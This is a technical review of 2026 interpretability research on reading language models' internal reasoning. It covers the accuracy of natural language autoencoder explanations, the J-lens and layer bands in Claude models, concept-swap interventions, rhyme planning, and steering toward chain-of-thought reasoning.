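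An explanation can also get a good reconstruction score while containing false statements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that one part of a sentence may identify an activation while another part misdescribes what it does. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true explanations scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But they scored higher than fluent rewrites with one, two or four false claims only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the reconstruction score is nevertheless the main criterion that users of NLAs apply.

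### How much do NLAs invent?

Researchers call false statements of this kind confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured them by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about that text. The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage on Korean historical records but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

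The researchers also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to be useful for checking individual claims. In practice, they read explanations for their themes and give more weight to specific claims that recur.

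The rule is sensible, but repeated claims are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations mostly reflect the same text and a single verbalizer may make the same mistake about all of them. The measurements also cover only claims about the input, such as whether a passage names a source, which a researcher can check by reading the passage. Claims that the model "suspects" something can't be checked this way.

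Lek and colleagues found that 76% to 93% of the claims in explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. A correct report of an unstated thought would also count as unsupported, so these figures don't measure how often the explanations are wrong about the model's thinking. The explanations still contained useful information, since another language model given only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

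When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The rate stayed flat for the Claude NLAs, but neither result suggests that more training of the same kind makes the text more truthful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead added a reward for claims that a language model judged true and a penalty for those it judged false. Adding a short final phase of this training made an NLA for Qwen3-8B substantially more accurate about its input, but using the method throughout training made the explanations vague.

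Bazzani and Mossing also found evidence that NLAs can reveal information that is hard to get by asking the model. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA explanations of its activations than when it read the original text.

### A test on competition mathematics

For studying reasoning, it matters more whether a verbalizer can describe steps that appear nowhere in the text. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, using about 900 competition problems from US middle schools and Hungarian high schools. The models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to take place in the activations. The prompt included ten solved examples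 and stated the problem five times, which improved accuracy a little. The NLA then described the activation at the last position before the answer.

Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on several criteria, including these three:

- **Method:** does the text indicate how the model tried to solve the problem?
- **Values:** does it give the intermediate results?
- **Coherence:** does it show reasoning that leads to the model's answer?

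The possible grades were absent, spurious, ambiguous, lax and strict. For method, "ambiguous" meant that a plausible method appeared somewhere in the text, "lax" that a reader could be reasonably confident the model had used it, and "strict" that the text spelled out every step. Three of the descriptions for Gemma show how the grades could differ:

| Problem | Relevant content of the description | Method | Values | Coherence |
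|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many diagonals does an octagon have? | The formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer, 20 | Lax | Absent | Lax |
| How much water do 12 boys and 3 leaders need, at 3 bottles each? | The number of people, 15, and the answer, 45, but also "15 × 4 = 15" | Ambiguous | Lax | Ambiguous |
| Three two-digit primes add up to 53. Two end in 3 and one in 7. Which is largest? | The primes 17 and 13, but not Gemma's wrong answer, 43 | Absent | Ambiguous | Absent |

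Even the octagon description doesn't show whether Gemma used the formula or merely recalled it alongside a memorised answer. Gemma could evaluate the formula for n = 8, and the formula appeared in the descriptions one layer before the answer did. Both facts are consistent with Gemma using the formula, but neither is strong evidence that it did.

Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Before these correct answers, 76% of the descriptions for Gemma and 60% of those for Llama at least hinted at reasoning that might have led to the answer, but only 16% for each model looked anything like a chain of thought. Before each model's 78 wrong answers, 14% of the descriptions for Gemma and 21% of those for Llama at least hinted at such reasoning, and one for Gemma and none for Llama resembled a chain of thought. The Qwen descriptions were much worse.

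The gap between right and wrong answers has two possible explanations. The models may have done less useful reasoning on the problems they got wrong. Or the verbalizer may have recovered the problem and the likely answer from the activation and made up steps to connect them, which is easier when the answer is right.

Hu and Greenblatt examined the second explanation by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate NLA descriptions using only the problem statements. Sonnet wrote ten imitations for each problem, and the reconstructor recovered the activation as accurately from the best one as from the real description. A single imitation usually did worse, and choosing the best of ten requires the real activation, which gives the imitations some help. Even so, the real descriptions' reconstruction scores are not evidence that the descriptions contain hidden reasoning, because text made up from the problem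 can score as well.

The reconstructions were also too inaccurate to track the details of a calculation. Hu and Greenblatt varied the price in a problem about buying soup and compared the activations. For all three models, the average activation across these variants was closer to each actual activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. The Gemma NLA's reconstructions reflected some of the differences between prices, but the Qwen NLA's seemed to reflect none.

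Steering on the descriptions gave equally weak support. When asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. Hu and Greenblatt edited this mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the resulting change in the reconstruction, and Gemma answered 6. But across 65 promising cases, such edits corrected 11 answers, while edits taken from a random other problem corrected 10. In many of these cases, disturbing the activation seems to have been enough, whatever the edit's content.

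The test doesn't show that all the reasoning in the descriptions is invented. These models may do little reasoning before an immediate answer, so even a perfect verbalizer would have little to describe. Gemma may also not have computed its answer by the layer that the NLA reads, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Preliminary probes could predict the first token of its answer about 80% of the time from the last layer, but from the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1".

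### Do the results apply to Claude's NLAs?

Anthropic uses NLAs to audit its own models, which are more capable than the three in the mathematics test, so the percentages may not carry over. A stronger model can solve harder problems without writing anything down, so its activations may contain more reasoning to describe. Results also varied widely among the open models, with the NLAs for Gemma and Llama doing much better than the one for Qwen.

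The reason for caution also applies to the Claude NLAs, because they use the same kind of loss and a similar warm start. Lek and colleagues had to reconstruct the evaluations because Anthropic had not released its code, but they found that the open NLAs roughly matched the published Claude results on classifying the source text and identifying its continuation. NLAs can evidently succeed on those tasks without giving an accurate account of hidden reasoning.

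A better reconstruction score may not mean better descriptions either. Among three Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 explained the smallest fraction of variance but did best on four of five other evaluations. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions mentioned plausible mathematical techniques increasingly often early in training, then less often, even as reconstruction kept improving. Hu and Greenblatt suggest running the mathematics test on NLAs for the most capable models. To be convincing, the descriptions from those NLAs would have to reflect changes in a problem's numbers and beat descriptions that another model had made up from the problem and the answer.

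## Which layers and token positions carry which information?

Even a short conversation produces thousands of residual stream vectors, so researchers have to choose which ones to read. Most start in the middle layers or a little later. The NLA for Gemma in the mathematics test, for example, used activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

In the first layers, an activation reflects little beyond the current token, because attention has had few chances to bring in information from other tokens. In the last layers, the activation has to produce scores for the next token. More abstract information, such as the topic of a passage or an intermediate result, should therefore be easiest to find in the middle layers.

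### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues tested this idea by applying the J-lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering depth from 0 to 100. Before about 38, the resulting word lists were mostly noise. Between about 38 and 92, they contained words for abstract concepts that persisted from one token to the next. In later layers, they mostly gave the next token. In one test, Claude copied a sentence containing "crookedly" while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. At the token "ook", the top word was "orange" across a range of layers, but in the last few it was "edly", the rest of the word.

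The boundaries rest on several measures:

| Measure | Before 38 | 38 to 92 | After 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peakedness of the lens's scores | Near zero | High | Lower |
| Persistence of the top word across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| How often the top words include the model's predicted next token | Mostly near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Somewhat larger |

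Peakedness here is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve. A value near zero means the scores for the whole vocabulary look like random noise, and a high value means a few words score far above the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they computed how similar every word's J-lens vector is to every other word's, then compared these patterns of similarity between layers. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "Tuesday" in both layers, this counts as agreement, even if the vectors point in different directions. The layers formed an early block covering about a third of the model, a long middle block and a short final one. The researchers note that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is.

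All these measures depend on the lens, so the noise in the first third could arise because early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to read what is there. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The J-lens vectors give some reason to suspect the lens, because in early layers they are confined to a small part of the space, which makes different words hard to tell apart whatever the activation contains. Probes can also find information at these depths. For example, Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes apparently detected whether a city and a country belong together.

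### A mixture of two countries

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the start of the middle band without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

input = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied α from 0 (only country B) to 1 (only country A). At each layer, they measured how far the activation h_α had moved from the one for pure B towards the one for pure A:

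share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

If a layer passes the mixture on unchanged, an input that is 40% country A should give a share of about 0.4. In the early layers, the share roughly followed α, the proportion of country A in the input. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold.

The researchers then set α to the most ambiguous value for each pair and looked at individual sentences. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. In later layers, they were mostly near 0 or 1, so one country dominated in most sentences. By about halfway through the model, shares in the J-space component of the activation had clearly split toward 0 or 1, while those in the rest of the activation were often still near 0.5.

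Because the share doesn't depend on the J-lens, this is the best evidence that something changes in the model itself around layer 38. But the change takes place over a range of layers, since the increase in α needed to move the share from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The experiment also tested only country names, using blended embeddings that the model never receives in normal use. The model may resolve other information, such as the topic of a passage, at a different depth.

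### How much fits in the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active J-lens vectors in each activation by reconstructing it with more and more vectors until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. The count was near zero in the first third of the model and was typically about 25 in the middle band, where these vectors still accounted for less than a tenth of the variance.

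The lens's top 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which were in the lens's top 25. With unrelated words, only about six of those read so far appeared anywhere in the middle band of layers, and one or two in a single layer. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words Claude had not yet reached. The J-space evidently represented the category rather than a memory of each word. When a list changed category, the old category's words dropped out of the top 25 within a few items.

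### Do other models have the same bands?

Neel Nanda wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) at Anthropic's request and reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it, but is less convinced by the details of the memory's structure. Some of these may have other explanations or may not generalise between models. The replication therefore supports the lens more than it supports the boundaries at 38 and 92.

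The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that the last layers also contain J-lens words, and that Gurnee and colleagues exclude these layers only because those words match the output. Gurnee and colleagues call this boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and offer no principled definition of it. Hoel also cites an outside analysis of open models, apparently based on Anthropic's released code, in which the CKA comparison shows no sharp division into three blocks. He describes these results as early and not an exact replication. Many of the open models in the analysis can solve multi-step problems, so if the results hold up, models do not need sharply separated bands to solve them.

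The late boundary matters little to someone who only wants to know where to read, because a list that repeats the next token is uninformative wherever that boundary falls. The early boundary matters more. The mixed-embedding experiment shows at what depth Claude commits to one interpretation of an ambiguous input, even if the commitment itself is, as Hoel argues, what anyone would expect. That depth could easily differ in another model, so researchers should measure it again rather than reuse the figure of 38.

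### Why do some methods point to the last layers?

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, locate reasoning mainly in the last quarter of the layers. They trained a separate SAE for each layer of several Qwen3 and Llama models. In each layer, they selected the features whose activity rose most when the model wrote a chain of thought instead of answering directly. The top five features in late layers were much more active than those in earlier layers. The activation vector's length (its ℓ₂ norm) followed the same pattern, and its rank correlation with feature activity across layers was 0.84–0.88 in four models.

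The paper gives a mathematical reason for the link. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular and the SAE rebuilds the activation h accurately, then

‖h‖² ≈ z₁² + z₂² + …

where the z's are the feature strengths. Adding active reasoning features therefore makes the vector longer.

But factors other than reasoning can also make a vector longer. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations may grow with depth on any text. Doubling an activation's length also roughly doubles the strength of its features, unless the SAE rescales its input. Comparing different texts at the same layer avoids this problem. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, activations were longer while the model wrote a chain of thought than while it answered directly. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, and the tokens with long activations in late layers included "if" and "but". Ma and colleagues' tests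 on SAEs showed that such words are easily mistaken for reasoning.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues also report that suppressing tokens with long activations in these layers harmed performance more than random suppression did. This suggests that the model uses something in those activations, but it doesn't show that earlier layers contribute less to the reasoning.

Dutta and colleagues also settled on the last layers as the best place to steer a model towards correct answers. Correctness could be decoded from most attention heads, but a method that steered the heads where it was easiest to decode lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%. They therefore scored each head by how strongly steering it would push the reply's first token towards those that usually begin correct answers. The total score per layer was close to zero in the first two-thirds of the model and rose sharply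 in the last four to six layers. On GSM8K, steering eight late heads raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 83.7%, and steering only one raised it to 75.1%.

The score favours late layers because, like the logit lens, it applies the unembedding matrix directly to a head's output and leaves out what later layers do to that output. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rank heads reliably across depths. They also tested steering only in groups of layers that ended with the last one, so they could have missed a good place to steer in the middle layers.

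A small steering intervention on the late heads led the model to write out a short derivation, so these heads may control how a reply begins more than how the model solves the problem. Computing the derivation takes all the layers, at many later positions, so the reasoning need not take place in the heads that can start it.

The same concept can also have different effects at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 prompts that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from layers 75–92 made Claude less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from layers 38–54 barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. The vector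 seems to help Claude avoid the word in the earlier layers and produce it in the later ones.

A layer that is best for one purpose can therefore be poor for another. Probes can succeed wherever information is available in some form, the J-lens needs it in a form close to words, and Dutta and colleagues' score increases with closeness to the output. Some properties may have no single best layer, which is one reason to combine layers, as Nikankin and colleagues did to predict the importance of reasoning steps.

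### Full stops, line breaks and the end of the message

Token position matters as much as layer depth. The end of a name, line or sentence is the first place where the model can have processed all of it. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model combines the two names at "Jordan" and retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before the text has mentioned sport. Later positions can then use attention to fetch the relevant fact.

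Line breaks can also carry information about the text before them. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, the J-lens listed "forty" at the line break after a 40-character line, along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

A full stop can also carry a plan. In another of their experiments, the prompt showed Claude a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A. One version said the latest outcome had made Claude happy, and another said it had made Claude sad. Both versions asked Claude to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, then reply with one letter. At the final full stop, the lens listed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strong in the lens. When the researchers swapped the two strategies'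 J-lens directions, Claude's answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

Nanda found this especially convincing, seeing no good reason for a full stop to represent such a choice if the model were only predicting the next token. The swap shows that Claude used the plan. Because the swaps in this group of experiments covered every token position, they don't show that the full stop was the crucial one.

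The oracle lens, which describes activations in short phrases, gave further evidence that activations at punctuation differ from those elsewhere. At most positions in Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases looked like continuations of the text, but at full stops, line breaks and the template's closing tags, they were often comments on the situation. For example, one phrase just before a faulty function's return statement named the error the code would cause. When the researchers let the model continue from the same point, it wrote the return statement. They had not trained the oracle lens to treat punctuation differently, so the difference probably comes from the activations.

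Researchers also often read activations at the last position before the reply, because the model has processed the whole message by then but written nothing. Dutta and colleagues computed their correctness directions from this position. In a test where Claude had to think of a sport and then name it, Gurnee and colleagues found "Soccer" in the lens output at the colon just before Claude gave that answer.

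The information at a position also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude the same unfinished passage after two different questions. When they asked for the next word, Claude correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens at any position in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, related words appeared at three positions. A concept's absence from the lens at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

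A model can also work on different tasks at different token positions. While copying a sentence, Claude had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2. In readings of its activations, fruit words appeared at the token "ook", and the answer, seven, appeared at "on". Across prompts like this one, when one task appeared at a token, the other appeared there 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. A researcher who read only one of those tokens would probably miss one of the tasks.

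### Positions along a chain of thought

In a reasoning model, most token positions lie in the chain of thought. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how activations change along this chain in seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They read only the final layer, so their results concern positions and don't show which layers matter. They trained probes to predict the correct answers to logic and mathematics problems from the activation at the latest token.

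On difficult problems, the probes generally became more accurate as the chain of thought progressed. Their accuracy stayed fairly stable on a factual task that needed little reasoning, and tended to fall on easy logic problems, where they were almost perfect from the start. Before the chain began, a probe's confidence in the correct answer barely predicted whether the model would succeed on the hardest logic tasks and on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.51–0.59 in two post-trained models. After the chain, the AUROC was 0.62–0.90.

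To find out what causes the change, Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced the instruction-tuned model's own reasoning with other text. Rows of dots, repetitions of the question and reasoning about an unrelated problem did not help. When they gave the model a chain written by another version of Qwen, probe accuracy moved closer to that version's. The content of the chain therefore mattered more than the extra computation or differences between the models' weights.

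The fairly ordinary explanation for this finding is that later in the chain, the text already contains more of the solution, sometimes including the answer, and the activations can reflect what is written there. To find reasoning that the model has not written down, researchers need to look at positions before the relevant steps appear.

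## Does the model take hidden steps before it answers?

A good place to look for unwritten reasoning is a two-step question that a chat model answers with a single token. The main example from Gurnee and colleagues is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". Claude may first identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have, or it may have learned to associate spinning webs directly with the number eight, without using the idea of a spider.

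The J-lens lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. In the middle layers it listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the concept can be decoded from the activations. To test whether Claude uses the concept, the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, and Claude's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

### Swapping a spider for an ant

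Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" in some layer. For an activation h, the swap is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying h by V⁺ gives the two coordinates c that best describe h as a combination of the two vectors, and σ swaps these coordinates. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors does not change. The researchers make the same swap at every token position.

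In an invented example, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (4.6, 0.8, 2). The pseudoinverse, which corrects for the overlap between the two vectors, gives coordinates of 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", with (0, 0, 2) left over. Swapping the two coordinates changes the activation to 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (3.4, 3.2, 2). Because of the overlap, a dot product of the original activation with the "ant" vector would have given 3.4 instead of 1.

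Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top choice became the answer that fits the replacement. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This criterion is strict because merely erasing the idea of a spider might stop Claude from saying "8" but would not steer it toward "6".

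Some failures probably come from the lens, which has vectors only for single tokens. "Tchaikovsky" takes several tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues could not make a swap work with the vector for the first one. When they used the template lens, which has vectors for whole words, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed Claude's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German".

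The hidden step can also be in a different language from the answer. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered with the Chinese word for "big", but the lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

### How much of the concept does the work?

The swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect an answer, but other directions for the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations from prompts that hint at the country in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split this vector into a J-space component, made from 25 J-lens vectors, and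 a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept (90 prompts) |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the new representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The experiment in the last row tests whether the remainder works indirectly, with later layers using it to work out the new concept again and write it into the J-space. Holding the J-space coordinates at their original values prevents this, and the effect almost disappears. The 6% may be slightly too low, because the fixed coordinates also keep the original concept available to later layers.

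The advantage of J-lens vectors over the remainder isn't simply built into the method. One would expect some advantage, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect the model's later words. But the lens selects directions that make Claude say "China", whereas answering the prompts requires facts about China, such as its capital.

### Two steps or one?

A swap could succeed even if the model does not take two steps. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Perhaps the model has a general direction for Frenchness, and "Paris" is roughly Frenchness plus a direction for capital cities. The model could then get Frenchness from "champagne" and the capital-city direction from "capital city" in parallel, and add the two. Swapping "France" for another country would still change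 the answer, because it would replace the Frenchness that "Paris" contains.

If the intermediate concept and the answer shared a direction in this way, swapping either one should take effect at about the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two swaps over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5, using the prompts on which the intermediate swap had succeeded. Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This is good evidence that Claude usually has the intermediate concept before the answer. Because this is a median, some of the individual successes could still depend on a shared direction.

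Nanda finds the shared-direction explanation unlikely for Claude, but could not rule it out for Qwen 3.6 27B. When Nanda's team repeated the two-step test on Qwen, swapping the intermediate had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris. In the rest of the replication, the multilingual swaps worked, as did a test in which the lens had to recover a misspelled word, but the arithmetic and rhyming tests failed. Nanda says that errors by the team or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain these failures.

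The Qwen result is a reason to compare the two swaps in every new model. Without that comparison, the weak effect would have counted as evidence of a hidden step.

### 21, 42, 49

Researchers can use arithmetic to check whether several hidden steps occur in the right order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The calculation has two intermediate results, 4 + 17 = 21 and 21 × 2 = 42.

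At the last token of the prompt, none of the three numbers appeared in the lens in the first third of the model's layers. They then rose through the rankings together and separated at around layer 71 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The number 21 reached the top first, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. It is unsurprising that 49 came last, since the last layers always show the next token, but the order of 21 and 42 is more informative because the model never writes either number.

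The researchers also intervened on the numbers and found that each one affected the answer at the depths where the lens had shown it. According to Nanda, they found the same layers using vectors computed from average differences in activations, so the result doesn't depend on the J-lens. Nanda adds that the paper shows only a sample of the layers, which may make the boundaries between the steps look sharper than they are.

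### Planning a rhyme

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a suitable word, and it reads better if it leads up to that word. Evidence from three methods suggests that Claude models choose the rhyme before they start the second line.

The first method was attribution. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", in a 2025 study. Before the model had written any of the second line, its activations already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit".

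The second experiment was a J-lens swap. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of that second line, before the model had written the word. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's activations, the line ended in "morning light".

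The change in the second-to-last word, from "coming" to "morning", is stronger evidence of planning than the change of rhyme, because a push towards "light" could affect the last word even if Claude chose the rhyme only when it got there. The "light" vector may instead directly favour words that often go with light, including "morning". A single couplet can't exclude this, and the rhyming test was one of those that failed on Qwen.

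The third method was the NLA edit that replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same first line as the Haiku study and steered the model only at the line break after it. In one case, the second line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

"Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or have its main effect at a different layer, or that the NLA may reconstruct it inaccurately.

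The agreement between the methods is stronger evidence than any single example, because the methods make different errors. A lens can miss a rhyme that can't be written as a single token, and an NLA can describe a rhyme that isn't there. But each method was applied to a different Claude model, and the two interventions described here each covered only one couplet, so they don't show how often the models plan.

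### What the model does without the J-space

A concept can appear in the lens even when the task at hand doesn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude eight short passages, each in an identifiable language, and swapped the name of that language for another. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the effect depended on the task:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
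| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, but Claude used it only in the first three. Claude must also represent the language in some other form, because it continued to write Spanish.

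In a similar test, the passages had lines of a fixed width. When Claude continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. A swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the length, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", although Claude never wrote a number.

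Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the J-space when it has to report information or use it flexibly, but can bypass the J-space in routine processing. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

The model's flexible use of J-space representations also has limits. If the J-space holds a general-purpose representation of France, swapping it for China should change the answer to any question about the country. In the researchers' example, the swap changed the answers about the capital, language and continent. They then tried 192 such swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category. Only 76 (40%) made the expected answer Claude's top choice, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

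Swaps failed mostly when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens's vectors for number words. Either would make it harder to follow arithmetic with the lens, although the lens worked well on the example with 21 and 42.

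### Removing the J-space

The swaps test one concept at a time. To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position. Their light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers. They left in place the direction for any word among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer.

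Heavy ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. When they did change, the model often lost something it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and gave a more generic continuation.

The researchers then tested ablation on fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation barely affected Sonnet's ability to answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, pick the odd one out, judge sentiment, tell whether sentences are grammatical, or find answers in a given text. But the ablated Sonnet did worse than the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets, and answering trivia and two-step questions.

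These results only roughly fit the distinction between flexible and routine processing. Answering a trivia question often takes only simple recall, which Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere count as automatic. The tasks the model could still do all let it choose its answer from a few labels or options, or copy it from the prompt. The J-space may be important for producing an answer from scratch, whether or not that requires reasoning.

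The mathematics benchmark GSM8K is a better comparison because the problems are the same and only the way of answering differs. Ablation did much less harm when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a written result no longer has to stay in the J-space, since the model can read it back from the text.

The ablation spares words that are likely to come next, which may also contribute to the difference between written reasoning and direct answers. When Claude is about to write an intermediate result, that number is a likely next token, so the ablation spares it. When Claude answers directly, the number is unlikely to be the next token at any position, so the ablation can remove it. The comparison therefore shows that direct answers depend more on the J-space contents that the ablation can remove, but it may exaggerate how little written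 reasoning depends on the J-space.

### Can a model reason without writing the steps?

Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row a model can take before it writes something. The model can take more steps if it writes down an intermediate result, because that result re-enters the model at the first layer. Several 2026 studies examined how much of the benefit of a chain of thought a model can get without writing one.

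He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for internal features that trigger step-by-step reasoning. They ran six chat models on 1,000 GSM8K training problems, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for a direct answer. They picked out the SAE features that differed most between the two conditions at the first step of the reply, and tested which ones improved accuracy when strengthened. Then they asked for direct answers to new problems and strengthened the chosen feature at the first step only. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and, in brackets, the average number of tokens in the reply.

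| Model | Direct | Direct, with steering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |

A single brief intervention can evidently replace the instruction to reason step by step. But the steered models wrote much longer replies, and Gemma's were longer than its ordinary chains of thought. The feature seems to make the model start writing out its reasoning, so the gain is not evidence of hidden steps. On the science benchmark GPQA, steering made little difference to the Llama 8B model (28.7% before, 28.2% after), though a chain of thought didn't help either. He and colleagues also report that suppressing the features lowers accuracy even when the prompt asks for a chain of thought.

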